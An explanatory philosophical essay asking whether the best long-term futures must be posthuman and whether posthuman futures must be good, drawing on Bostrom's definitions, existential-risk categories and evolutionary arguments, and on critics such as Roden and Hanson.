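# Must a Posthuman Future Be a Good One? Change, Improvement and Desirable Futures

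## What change, improvement and "posthuman" mean

A posthuman is a hypothetical future being with abilities far beyond those of any human alive today, such as staying healthy for centuries or understanding thoughts that no human brain could. Such beings might be altered humans, their distant descendants, or minds that run on computers. Transhumanists, broadly, hope that humanity will one day become posthuman or give rise to posthumans. In *The penalty of Adams*, Milan Ćirković (2026) uses "transhumanism" in its widest sense, for any thought or action that assumes that the human condition is not final and that knowledge can improve it. Bioconservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama have resisted the transhumanist project.

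The word "improve" matters in that definition. Every improvement is a change, because nothing is better than itself, but a change can also make things worse or leave them exactly as good as they were. So anyone who wants a much better future has to want a different one, though a different future may not be worth wanting.

Talk of "progress" can obscure the difference between change and improvement. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) warns against using the word for the growth of technological capability, since it is far from a conceptual truth that more capability makes things go better. Perhaps the two have gone together in the past, with many big exceptions, but that would be an empirical pattern, and it could stop. Bostrom prefers the neutral term "technological development".

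### What makes a change an improvement

A claim that something is an improvement is incomplete until the speaker specifies what changes, from what baseline, by what standard, and for whom. Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it improves on the present, because they have specified these things differently.

A drug that doubles a person's memory improves the memory but may not improve the person's life, since they may now be unable to stop reliving a bereavement. David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan for the distinction that enhancing a capacity means making it work more effectively, which does not imply that its bearer is better off. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, allows for this gap by calling a set of capacities valuable if lives that include it would tend to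 go well across a very wide range of plausible circumstances. Money is valuable in this everyday sense, although its owner may be robbed and murdered for it.

Getting from good lives to a good society takes a further argument. Bostrom's 2008 paper is about how well a life goes for the person living it, and he explicitly sets aside costs, risks, side effects and social consequences, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still expect a society of posthumans to be a disaster.

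The baseline matters just as much. Suppose people live slightly better than we do for a million years and then die out. That is an improvement on the present and an enormous improvement on extinction next century, but it may be a terrible waste compared with the best humanity could have achieved. The choice of baseline also limits what follows from the asymmetry. An improvement has to differ from its baseline, but the baseline need not be the present. If the alternative is collapse, a world that merely stays as it is counts as an improvement. Even where improvement does require a departure from the present, better institutions or medicine would be departures too. It takes a separate argument to show that humans themselves must change, let alone become posthuman.

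Whether a change is an improvement also depends on the standard used. People may judge a future by its happiness, its achievements, or how far it satisfies someone's desires. Present humans may not share their successors' values, so there is a separate dispute about whose values determine whether a transformation counts as progress.

Bostrom distinguishes two theses that are easy to confuse. One is that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good. The other is that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. The first doesn't imply the second, because a posthuman life might be very good for whoever has it even if becoming posthuman would not benefit an existing person. Bostrom defends both theses, arguing that most people now alive could benefit from taking up some posthuman way of living.

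### Two claims about the long-term future

A future counts as posthuman here if posthumans make up its society or hold the power in it. The necessity claim, that every very good long-run future is posthuman, is different from the sufficiency claim, that every posthuman future is good.

Neither claim implies the other. The necessity claim is that no future that stays human is very good, which leaves open how posthuman futures turn out. The sufficiency claim is only about posthuman futures, so it could be true however human ones turn out. A grid makes this easier to see.

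| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | People much like us go on living joyful, creative lives full of friendship and love | Civilization collapses, the easily mined coal and oil are gone, and the survivors never rebuild |
| **Posthuman** | Healthy 170-year-olds invent new art forms and work to relieve suffering | One uploaded mind outgrows everybody else and arranges the world to suit itself |

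Both good examples come from Bostrom's 2008 paper. The good human life is his picture of eighty years of joy, achievement and love, extended here from one person to a civilization. The good posthuman life comes from a vignette whose hero has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, and listens to music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak. Both bad examples come from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002). The upload in the last one is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer.

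The sufficiency claim is false if even one possible future belongs in the bottom right cell. Such a future does not affect the necessity claim, which is false only if a possible future in the top left cell is very good and not merely pleasant. Someone can therefore hold both claims, either one, or neither.

Prominent transhumanists do not hold the sufficiency claim. Bostrom explicitly rejects it, saying that some posthuman possibilities are wretched, as are some human ways of living. Ćirković, who defends transhumanism forcefully, argues that a world without humans in the bodily sense could still have our values, but adds that none of these outcomes follows with metaphysical necessity. His claim that such a world need not be bad is much weaker than the sufficiency claim. Erik Hoel, by contrast, defends the top left cell. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic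 Perspective, he wants longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, to make keeping humanity human a central aim alongside avoiding extinction.

### Three definitions of "posthuman"

How plausible either claim looks depends heavily on who counts as posthuman. Bostrom's 2008 definition goes by capacities. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technological means. He lists three such capacities:

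- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to situations and to other people with fitting feelings.

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. A tyrant who stays healthy for a thousand years is posthuman, so the sufficiency claim fails almost at once. The necessity claim is easier to accept than it sounds, because a future is posthuman even if its people differ from us only in how long they stay healthy. Someone who recoils from swarm minds and machine civilizations might still agree that the best futures contain people who are fit at 200.

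In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom needs a word for the state of a whole civilization, and he defines a "posthuman condition" quite differently. It has at least one of these characteristics:

- a population of more than a trillion;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people whose cognitive abilities exceed today's human maximum by over two standard deviations;
- the power, for most people most of the time, to decide almost entirely what their senses take in;
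- psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these.

A civilization of a trillion ordinary humans spread across many planets would meet this definition, even though nobody's nature had changed and none of them were posthuman. Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, and intends it only for a rough survey of scenarios. Under this definition, though, if a very good future must be one in which people seldom suffer, the fifth condition alone makes every very good future posthuman, and the necessity claim is true by definition. The sufficiency claim is just as easy to refute, because a trillion miserable people meet the first condition.

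The same failed future can count as human or posthuman, depending on the definition. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to keep humanity below the posthuman level forever. In 2009, discussing what could hold humanity on a permanent plateau, he wondered whether mind control on that scale might itself alter the human condition enough to count as posthuman.

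Roden tries to define "posthuman" without reference to value. His basic thesis is that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. These "wide descendants" include artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploads as well as children. He defines ceasing to be human in terms of the Wide Human, a planet-wide network of interdependent people, languages, institutions and machines. Anything that depends on this network and contributes to it belongs to it, including pets and toothbrushes. A posthuman is a wide descendant that has left the network through technical alteration and can function and reproduce without it, or a wide descendant of such a being.

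In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden explains that he deliberately avoids the word "enhancement" because a neutral notion of alteration does not presuppose a common measure of human and posthuman capacities. Posthumans might lose some capacities that we have and gain others for which we have no concepts. He imagines beings who think together in a rich medium other than language and eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. It is unclear whether such beings would be above or below us. Another of his cases is the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective with formidable intelligence whose individual members can no longer reflect or act for themselves.

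This definition makes the necessity claim far more demanding. Bostrom's cheerful 170-year-old, who still has friends, volunteers, and speaks a language that grew out of English, has presumably not left the Wide Human. A world full of such people would be posthuman for Bostrom but human for Roden, and if it were very good, it would be a counterexample to the necessity claim in Roden's sense. The definition doesn't support the sufficiency claim either, since independence from the human network doesn't guarantee anything worth having, and Roden thinks that nobody can evaluate posthumans before they exist.

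"Posthumanism" has another meaning in the humanities. In a summary of Roden's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher describes critical posthumanism as an attack on the idea that humans are unified, rational, self-governing subjects set apart from the world. That is a thesis about what people already are, and it neither supports nor undermines the two claims.

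The 2008 definition is the best default for stating those claims. It is about beings rather than population totals, it is fairly precise, and it leaves both claims open to argument, even though the sufficiency claim is easy to refute.

### Good by definition

Some writers settle the question by definition. The British bioethicist John Harris defines an enhancement as "anything that makes a change, a difference for the better". According to a 2009 review, the main premise of his book *Enhancing Evolution* is "If it wasn't good for you, it wouldn't be enhancement". From this premise, Harris argues that enhancement is permissible and may even be obligatory.

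A critic writing for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, accepts that enhancements are good in Harris's sense, and calls this necessarily and trivially true. But if only beneficial changes count as enhancements, the word doesn't help anyone decide about an actual technology, because they must know that a gene edit or a brain implant is beneficial before they can call it an enhancement. The same critic notes that what is good for one person may not be good for the community. So a world could become worse even if every individual change in it were an enhancement in Harris's sense. His usage is also not standard. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix A* to his book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, gives up on a clear definition of "enhancement" and groups it with "obscenity" and "justice" among the words that resist one. It is safer to use the word for any technological increase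 in a human capacity, and to ask separately whether the increase is an improvement.

The economist Robin Hanson would drop the word "posthuman". In *Avoid "Posthuman" Label*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that talk of a natural passage from human to posthuman turns our descendants into "others", less worthy of our help and loyalty, before anyone has named the traits in which they fall short. He notes that we treat our ancestors differently, counting those of the last million years as part of the "us" that matters, though many of them might have rejected us. He advises that we first describe the kinds of descendants we may have, say how they would differ from us, and decide which differences matter, and only then argue, if at all, about who has become a "them".

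Hanson draws on the bioethicist David Lawrence, who distinguishes three senses of "human": membership of a biological species, membership of a community with a certain moral status, and an ideal of what matters about those who matter. Lawrence suggests that to be posthuman is to be "more human than human", meaning that posthumans would embody the traits we pride ourselves on better than we do. This comes close to making posthumans good by definition, much as Harris does with enhancement.

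Hanson's advice works well as a test. "Every very good future is posthuman" is hard to assess. A person can more easily consider, and reject, the claim that people live for more than 500 years in every very good future. But a philosopher who wants to discuss all radical departures from present humanity at once still needs a general term. Bostrom uses "posthuman" because readers will look for his theses under that label, though he says the word may cause more confusion than clarity.

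### Four kinds of existential disaster

In 2002 Bostrom built the difference between reaching posthumanity and reaching a good future into a classification that many later writers took over. An existential risk, as he defines it, is one whose bad outcome would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or reduce its potential permanently and drastically. Such an outcome can take four forms:

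- In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth.
- In a crunch, human life goes on in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization comes into being, but it evolves slowly and irreversibly towards one of two ends: the things we value vanish completely, or they survive to only a minute fraction of the degree that was achievable.

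In Bostrom's classification, a crunch is a human future that fails, while shrieks and whimpers are posthuman futures that fail. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave his shriek scenarios substantial probability. Anyone who accepts that all of these outcomes are possible cannot also accept the sufficiency claim.

Bostrom assumes something close to the necessity claim when he classifies the cases, so the classification can't be used as evidence for that claim. He compares each outcome with what humanity could have become, which means a shriek could be a better world than today's and still count as a disaster. The top left cell of the grid is a civilization of ordinary people who live happily for a million years. If they can never become posthuman, their civilization is a crunch by the wording of his definition. If they could, but each generation freely declines, then "thwarted",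 the word he uses for a crunch, hardly fits. By 2013 he had changed the standard from posthumanity to technological maturity, and renamed the failures short of extinction permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

Bostrom says we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In one of his examples, the answer depends on whom the future should be desirable for. Many people now alive would like to become posthuman, and one might think that a desirable posthuman world would include as many of them as possible. Suppose humanity makes a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world, but only after eighty years. Without a breakthrough in life extension, or the widespread freezing of the dead for later revival, almost everyone alive at the start will miss it. This outcome is a shriek, and so an existential disaster, if "desirable" means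 desirable for them, but it may be a triumph if the word means desirable for whoever is around to enjoy it. Bostrom calls this a profound problem about value and leaves it unsolved.

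## The case that the best futures must be posthuman

The necessity claim sounds extravagant, but a fairly simple argument leads to it. Bostrom supplies most of the materials, although he does not set them out in this form:

1. Some very great goods are open only to beings with posthuman capacities.
2. The future may be very long.
3. In a long future, a civilization that forgoes those goods forever loses most of the value it could have attained.
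4. A future that loses most of the attainable value is not a very good one.

It follows that every very good long-run future is posthuman.

The fourth premise mostly defines "very good". It compares a future with the best one available, not with the present. Anyone who would call a future very good simply because its people flourish for a million years can reject this premise without addressing the other three.

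### Three capacities worth having

Bostrom's main case for the first premise is in his 2008 paper. Bostrom begins by sorting objections to posthumanity into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody will ever be able to create posthumans.
- Level 1: creating them would be too risky, expensive or distracting.
- Level 2: their arrival would be bad for society.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human ones.
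- Level 4: even if posthuman lives are as good as ours or better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

He answers only the level 3 and level 4 objections, which correspond to his two theses about the value of being posthuman and of becoming posthuman. The necessity claim is vulnerable to objections at other levels. If the level 0 objection is right, the goods in question are unattainable, so a future without them misses nothing it could have had. The level 4 objection matters less to the necessity claim, because a future could be very good even if nobody alive today benefits from it.

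He supports his view by arguing that people already value the three capacities on his list, and that those who have most of them tend to want more. He regards the view as a conservative extension of ordinary values, and thinks denying it would mean giving up many common beliefs.

Bostrom starts with healthspan. Economists estimate how much people value survival from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $700 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death, they value a "statistical life" at $7 million. That was roughly the median for prime-aged American workers in a 2003 meta-analysis that Bostrom cites, while a European Union study recommended between €0.9 million and €3.5 million. He also cites health economists who think that better health raised American living standards in the twentieth century as much as all other growth in consumption combined.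 These figures are good evidence that people will pay a lot to avoid dying early, but much weaker evidence that they want to live for 500 years.

When pollsters ask how long people would like to live, many name an age between 85 and 90. In a 2005 American poll, only 27% wanted to reach 100 or more, given what they expected old age to be like. But in the same poll, 64% said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects the answers differ because people use the plain question to show that they have come to terms with death, but treat the question about diet as a practical choice. Another possibility is that people picture a healthier centenarian when diet and exercise are mentioned. Either way, the poll is about living to 100, which some people already do, so it doesn't measure how many people want a posthuman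 lifespan.

The evidence from old people is more direct. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. A survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries found that life satisfaction rises slightly between people's twenties and their eighties. Bostrom argues that people who have reached a given age are the best judges of whether another year is worth having, and that most people at every age reached so far think it is. He concedes in a footnote that if the fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges. Even if people always want one more year, the nine-hundredth may add less to a life than the thirtieth.

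Longer lives may matter even less for a civilization as a whole. A long life may be a great good for the person who has it, but one person who lives a thousand good years may enjoy no more in total than ten people who each live a hundred. A civilization can contain a billion years of good living without anyone reaching 120. So healthspan alone gives little support to the third premise.

Cognition looks more promising. People value their minds. American public spending on education was 5.7% of GDP in 2003, and many people drink coffee to stay alert. Bostrom grants that someone might want to be slightly cleverer without wanting to be vastly cleverer. But gifted people seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else, and musical people usually practise more than those with no ear for music. Money and fame explain some of this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books,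 instruments and paints. He guesses that the most talented would still be at least as likely as the others to work hard at their talents. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its appeal for the talented the way extra money does for the rich. He thinks it would be odd if gains in ability were rewarding throughout the present human range but worthless beyond it.

This evidence is weak. Bostrom himself calls it anecdotal and notes that talented people may have become talented because they cared more to begin with. Although a gradual levelling-off remains possible, the evidence makes a sudden drop at the edge of the human range implausible, and his first thesis requires little more than that.

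Emotional capacity is the hardest of the three to define, because what counts as a better emotional character depends on one's values. Bostrom begins with things people already try to do, such as hating less, overcoming phobias and responding to others with more empathy. He suspects there are valuable feelings that our brains cannot produce. Young children can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be in the same position with posthuman emotions. Differently built minds might also feel constant bliss without becoming manic, and use degrees of pleasure to guide their actions as we use pleasure and pain. But he doesn't commit to the view that posthuman emotional capacities are possible.

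Bostrom's most general argument does not depend on any one capacity. Posthuman capacities would make possible many more kinds of lives, thoughts and feelings than human ones do, so the small human range is unlikely to contain all the best of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge describes the plains, lakes, forests and sea beyond, and the tribe can reasonably expect to find great riches there, as well as great dangers. The dangers do not undermine the first premise, which requires only that some posthuman possibilities be very good.

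He calls all this prima facie evidence. Wanting something does not make it valuable, even if the people who want it are best placed to judge, since they might change their minds if they knew more. He also assumes that posthumans would live in a society adapted to them, with opportunities broadly like those our society offers us, and says this is not a prediction. Within those limits, the first premise is plausible.

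### Good, very good and best

Even if all of this succeeds, Bostrom has shown only that some posthuman lives would be very good. The necessity claim adds that no human future would be, and he does not argue for that in the paper. He comes closer in *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), where he writes as a posthuman who introduces himself to a present-day human as one of the reader's possible futures. A 2007 blog post, also titled *Letter from Utopia*, quotes the posthuman's warning that "technology is necessary to participate in this way of life". But a reader could accept that and still think some human way of life is just as good.

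The third premise therefore depends on how large the difference is. Suppose the best possible human civilization produces 100 units of value a year and the best posthuman one produces 130. The best future is then posthuman, but the human civilization still achieves 77% of the attainable value, so most of it isn't lost. If the posthuman civilization produces 1,000 units, the human one achieves only a tenth of the attainable value.

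Bostrom gives little help in choosing between these cases. In a footnote, he says it would be hard to determine whether gains in capacity become more or less valuable at higher levels, or by how much. Yet a few pages later he writes that such gains appear to become more valuable for many cognitive faculties. The third premise depends on this stronger statement, and the only evidence for it is the eagerness of gifted people.

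The claim that the *best* future is posthuman is much easier to defend, because any difference in value, however small, is enough to make it true. One simple argument is that if posthumans keep every option humans have and gain some new ones, their best future can't be worse than ours. Someone who could live for a thousand years can still choose to die at 80, and Bostrom points out that a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. This argument fails if some goods depend on lacking an option. Perhaps courage in the face of death means less to someone who could have avoided dying. In response to a similar objection, Bostrom says that posthumans could also be vulnerable, dependent and limited.

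The argument gives no reason to think that a merely good future must be posthuman. Bostrom observes that most of us will never reach some levels of well-being within the present human range. A civilization could improve enormously, without producing any posthumans, by making everyone as healthy, capable and happy as the most fortunate people alive today. This would be a common-sense utopia, a free, happy and abundant society recognizably like ours. Defenders of the necessity claim need to show that such a society would miss most of what was possible.

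### What a long future adds

The length of the future does not by itself change how much a human future is worth relative to a posthuman one. If a human civilization produces *h* units of value a year and a posthuman one produces *p*, then over *T* years they produce *hT* and *pT*, so the human future is worth *h/p* as much as the posthuman one for any *T*. A longer future increases the total value at stake, but it changes the ratio only if posthumans would last longer or grow more numerous, or if human goods would eventually run out.

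Posthumans might well grow more numerous. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would leave billions or tens of billions of planets for humans to settle. A civilization of digital minds could grow larger still. If the value of a future is the total welfare in it, the posthuman future could be better simply because it contains more lives, even if each were no better than a good human one. But as Baum and colleagues point out, some ethical theories judge a future by average quality of life, and others by the survival and flourishing of humanity, whatever its size. On those theories, larger numbers don't support the third premise.

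One argument is that human goods could run out. Bostrom thinks that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless the person's mind kept growing. Repetition is less of a problem for a civilization, because each generation falls in love and hears Mozart for the first time. It would be a serious loss for a civilization only if both much of the future's value lies in new discoveries or works of art and human minds would eventually exhaust the ones within their reach.

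The length of the future also makes the word "forever" in the third premise important. If value accrues at a steady rate for a billion years, staying human for the first million loses at most 0.1% of the total, so the argument gives little reason to hurry. Delay can matter more if value grows. Baum and colleagues compare civilizations that start growing exponentially at different times. The late starter catches up if both eventually reach the same ceiling, but without a ceiling, a delay of ten doubling periods leaves it at about a thousandth of the other's size at every later date.

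### What could keep humanity human?

A civilization might stay human forever because it cannot change or because it refuses to. The crunches that Bostrom listed in 2002 include both kinds of case:

- civilization collapses, and the survivors never manage to rebuild it;
- a world government, or some other stable social order, stops technological progress for good, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*;
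- "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people have more children, turn humanity into *homo philoprogenitus*, a duller but more fertile species;
- the technology needed to become posthuman proves too difficult.

He largely dismisses the dysgenic scenario because IQ scores rose dramatically in the twentieth century and natural selection is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

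The evidence on collapse is less settled. In 2009 Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but never be able to recover from. Baum and colleagues are gloomier, and tentatively suggest that if a catastrophe destroys industry, its recovery and its permanent loss are about equally likely. Survivors would have fewer easily accessible fossil fuels, the first industrial revolution may have been a historical fluke, and a warm period between ice ages may allow only a few thousand years for a second one.

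Crunches are an unreliable guide to how much humanity would lose by staying human, because most of them are bad for other reasons. The survivors of a collapse would be poor, and the subjects of Huxley's world state are not free. The necessity claim is hardest to defend when a civilization is rich and free but stays human.

Bostrom doubts that humanity could remain in its current condition for long. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition, and if getting there takes a long series of feasible steps, people will presumably complete them eventually. A technical barrier could prevent this only if it blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence all at once. Humanity could also decide to stop, but that would work only if enough people turned against further development, no country or underground movement could continue it, and the policy survived for tens of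 thousands of years and beyond.

Even a small chance of becoming posthuman each century adds up over time. Suppose that in each century there is a 1% chance that someone breaks through to a posthuman condition. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.004% after 100,000. Humanity can expect to stay human indefinitely only if the chance per century falls towards zero fast enough. Bostrom gives the example that this might happen under a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control.

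This suggests another argument for the necessity claim, one that doesn't appeal to goods beyond human reach. If only permanent control could keep humanity human, and if life under permanent control could not be very good, then no permanently human future would be very good. But a permanent rule need not be tyrannical, since people could ban slavery for a million years without living in a police state. In 2002 Bostrom himself suggested that a posthuman world might need a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organization, to stop competition from eliminating the things we value. He thought it could be a democratic world government with great diversity. If lasting enforcement could be benign among posthumans, it presumably could be among humans too.

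Every generation could also freely choose to stay human, though this is unlikely. The necessity claim covers every very good future, however improbable, so Bostrom's doubts that such a civilization would last do not show that it would be worse.

The same applies to what Baum and colleagues call status quo trajectories, in which civilization stays broadly recognizable to people today. They think such trajectories are unlikely to continue into the distant future, because mass extinctions are too frequent, technology is changing too quickly, and the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. They admit that they may be underestimating how durable our civilization is, or how hard radical breakthroughs will be to achieve. Even if they are right, leaving the status quo doesn't require becoming posthuman. Escaping the Sun takes spacecraft and self-sufficient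 colonies, and ordinary humans might live in those.

### Descent without improvement

Even if nobody ever alters a human being, our distant descendants probably won't be *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9% of species that ever existed on Earth are extinct, and notes that a species can disappear by turning into another as well as by dying out. Baum and colleagues think our descendants are likely to become a different species through genetic drift, the random change over generations in how common genes are. They use "human civilization" for any civilization that traces back to people alive today, to avoid having to ask whether a future civilization is still human.

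If "posthuman" just means descended from humans but no longer of our species, then nearly every sufficiently long future is posthuman, whether good or terrible. The claim that the best futures must be posthuman is then roughly true, but only because of how long those futures last, and it gives nobody a reason to want such descendants or to try to produce them.

Drift does not establish the claim in the relevant sense either, because it need not raise any capacity. *Homo philoprogenitus* would be a new species with duller minds than ours, but it would not be posthuman by Bostrom's 2008 definition, or by Roden's, which requires technical alteration. Conversely, Bostrom allows that a being with posthuman capacities might still count as human, if we use the word generously.

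### *Deep Utopia* and after

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Machines make human labour obsolete, and humanity enters "post-instrumentality", a condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to the publisher's description, Simon & Schuster's *Deep Utopia*, human nature would also become fully malleable, and we would have to sacrifice some old values while realizing new ones to wonderful degrees. In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes the change from Bostrom's earlier work on AI risk as a move from an existential threat to an "existentialist" one.

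Post-instrumentality is a problem for humans as well as posthumans, because ordinary people with sufficiently capable machines would also have nothing they needed to do. Freedom and abundance may therefore not be enough to make a human future very good. One reviewer, whom Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom thinks we are not cut out for perfection. If so, people might have to change to flourish in a world without problems. This is a new reason to take the necessity claim seriously, but a modest change in what people find satisfying might be enough, without anyone becoming posthuman.

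*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that there is a limit to how badly things could go in a deep utopia, because it would have safe "wireheading", technology that produces pleasure directly in the brain. Anyone who could find nothing better to do could live in perfect bliss forever. Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss this outcome by reflex. Permanent bliss is arguably beyond any present human's emotional capacity, so if such a life would be very good, it is an example of a very good posthuman life, though it does not show that a human life could not be as good.

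Reviewers disagree about how much Bostrom's book settles. *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, describes him as cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia, though plainly dissatisfied with the world as it is. Another reviewer, whom Hanson quotes, complains that Bostrom surveys possible answers and then runs out of time on page 427 before answering his main question. On these accounts, he explores what a very good future might be like without arguing that it must be posthuman.

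In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported Bostrom's theoretical estimate that advanced AI could eventually help raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. In 2009 he had already calculated that a person who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. These estimates bear on the level 0 objection, that nobody will ever be able to create posthumans, but they don't show how much a civilization of good eighty-year lives would be missing.

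## Why a posthuman future can still be a bad one

The tyrant who stays healthy for a thousand years refutes the sufficiency claim. Someone who gives up that claim can still hold that nearly all posthuman futures would be good and that the tyrants would be rare accidents. Whether that is plausible depends on what causes bad futures. There is little to worry about if they require unusual bad luck, but good futures will be much harder to get if bad ones can result from ordinary things like tinkering, competition and slightly mistaken goals.

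### Changing what already works

A complicated thing that works well is hard to improve by accident. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher illustrated this with a geometrical model. He represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a step in a random direction. The best possible combination of traits is another point some distance away. With only one trait, a step half that distance has an even chance of being an improvement, because it goes either towards the best point or away from it. With 100 traits, a step of the same length is an improvement only about 0.6% of the time, because almost every direction is mostly sideways. A step one-tenth of the distance is still an improvement about 31% of the time. The odds get worse as the change gets bigger and as more traits matter.

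Becoming posthuman would be a huge change to an organism with many traits. But nobody proposes making that change at random, and how much the organism could improve depends on the standard used to judge it. A design that is nearly optimal for leaving descendants may be far from optimal for living happily.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a way to tell promising changes from foolish ones. They point out that medicine often harms people, even though it is usually meant only to repair them. By the estimates they cite, medical treatment causes 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States. Enhancing a healthy body should be harder still. So for any proposed enhancement, they ask why, if the change would be so good, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge" and think there are three kinds of good answer to it.

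One reason a useful enhancement may not have evolved is that the tradeoffs were different for our ancestors. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, the extra energy a bigger brain needed could outweigh its benefits, and a baby with a bigger head might not fit through the birth canal. People in rich countries now have plenty of food, and doctors can perform caesarean sections. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb might therefore benefit people today, even though it would have harmed their ancestors. Bostrom and Sandberg are warier of drugs that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

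Evolution may also have favoured reproductive success over something we value. Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. Our bodies could presumably have evolved to produce a similar substance, so extra compassion probably reduced our ancestors' chances of passing on their genes. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that more compassionate people would have spared enemies who later came back, made less convincing threats of revenge, and helped others more than they could expect to gain from it. But we might welcome these effects. If nobody can explain how a change would have reduced reproductive success, we have reason to suspect that it does some harm nobody has noticed.

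The last kind of answer is that evolution could not make the improvement. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, for whom appendicitis was life-threatening. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so natural selection could not shrink it away gradually, though a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to fail or backfire if none of these answers fits. Even an answer that fits removes only one reason for pessimism, and they still want clinical trials. Thirteen years later, in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe again warned that attempts to enhance complex systems we barely understand often backfire.

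The test is most useful for modest changes to human bodies. Evolution could never have produced an upload that rewrites its own mind, which explains why we are not already like that but gives us no reason to think the upload would turn out well. Radical changes are also harder to trial. Doctors can give a pill to a thousand people, compare them with a thousand others, and withdraw it if it does harm. Nobody can do that with the transformation of a whole civilization, especially if the transformed beings can refuse to go back.

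Because what evolution favours differs from what we value, people may be able to improve on evolution's results, but leaving the future to evolution is also risky. Many people value contraception, for example, though it reduces the number of their descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg note that evolution may eventually produce people who dislike contraceptives or want as many children as possible.

### How competition could remove what we value

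Competition can also trap a species in a way of life that is bad for its members. Peacocks would probably be better off if they all had smaller tails, but peahens prefer big ones, so a peacock that was the only one with a small tail would leave no chicks. Bostrom and Sandberg joke that peafowl could have solved the problem by coordinating through their own United Nations.

Bostrom described a posthuman version of this trap in 2002, and at greater length in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and could redesign themselves to compete better before they lost to rivals. Some might spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything they value that doesn't help them compete, while others put everything into growth. The hobbyists would then grow more slowly,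 and their share of the total would shrink.

A small handicap matters if it lasts. Suppose the growers' resources increase by 2% a year, while the hobbyists, who spend a tenth of their gains on hobbies, manage 1.8%. If the two groups start out equal, the hobbyists own only about 12% of the combined resources after 1,000 years, though they are more than 50 million times richer than when they started. Growth like that can't go on for many thousands of years, because even a very large supply of resources would run out. After that, the hobbyists' future depends on whether they can keep what they have.

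Bostrom therefore distinguishes two ways hobbyists could lose. If property rights are almost perfectly secure, hobbyists lose only in relative terms, and whether this counts as a whimper depends on how much value the future loses. If rights are insecure, more efficient rivals may take the hobbyists' resources and drive them to extinction.

Competition could threaten art, play and friendship, even though evolution produced the creatures who enjoy them. Bostrom argues that these activities presumably helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but that nothing guarantees they will stay useful. A digital mind, for example, might prove its abilities with a test score instead of a poem. In one of the companion paper's scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialized modules, until no conscious being is left. In another, conscious beings survive but do nothing except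 work. Both civilizations could still be enormously rich and inventive.

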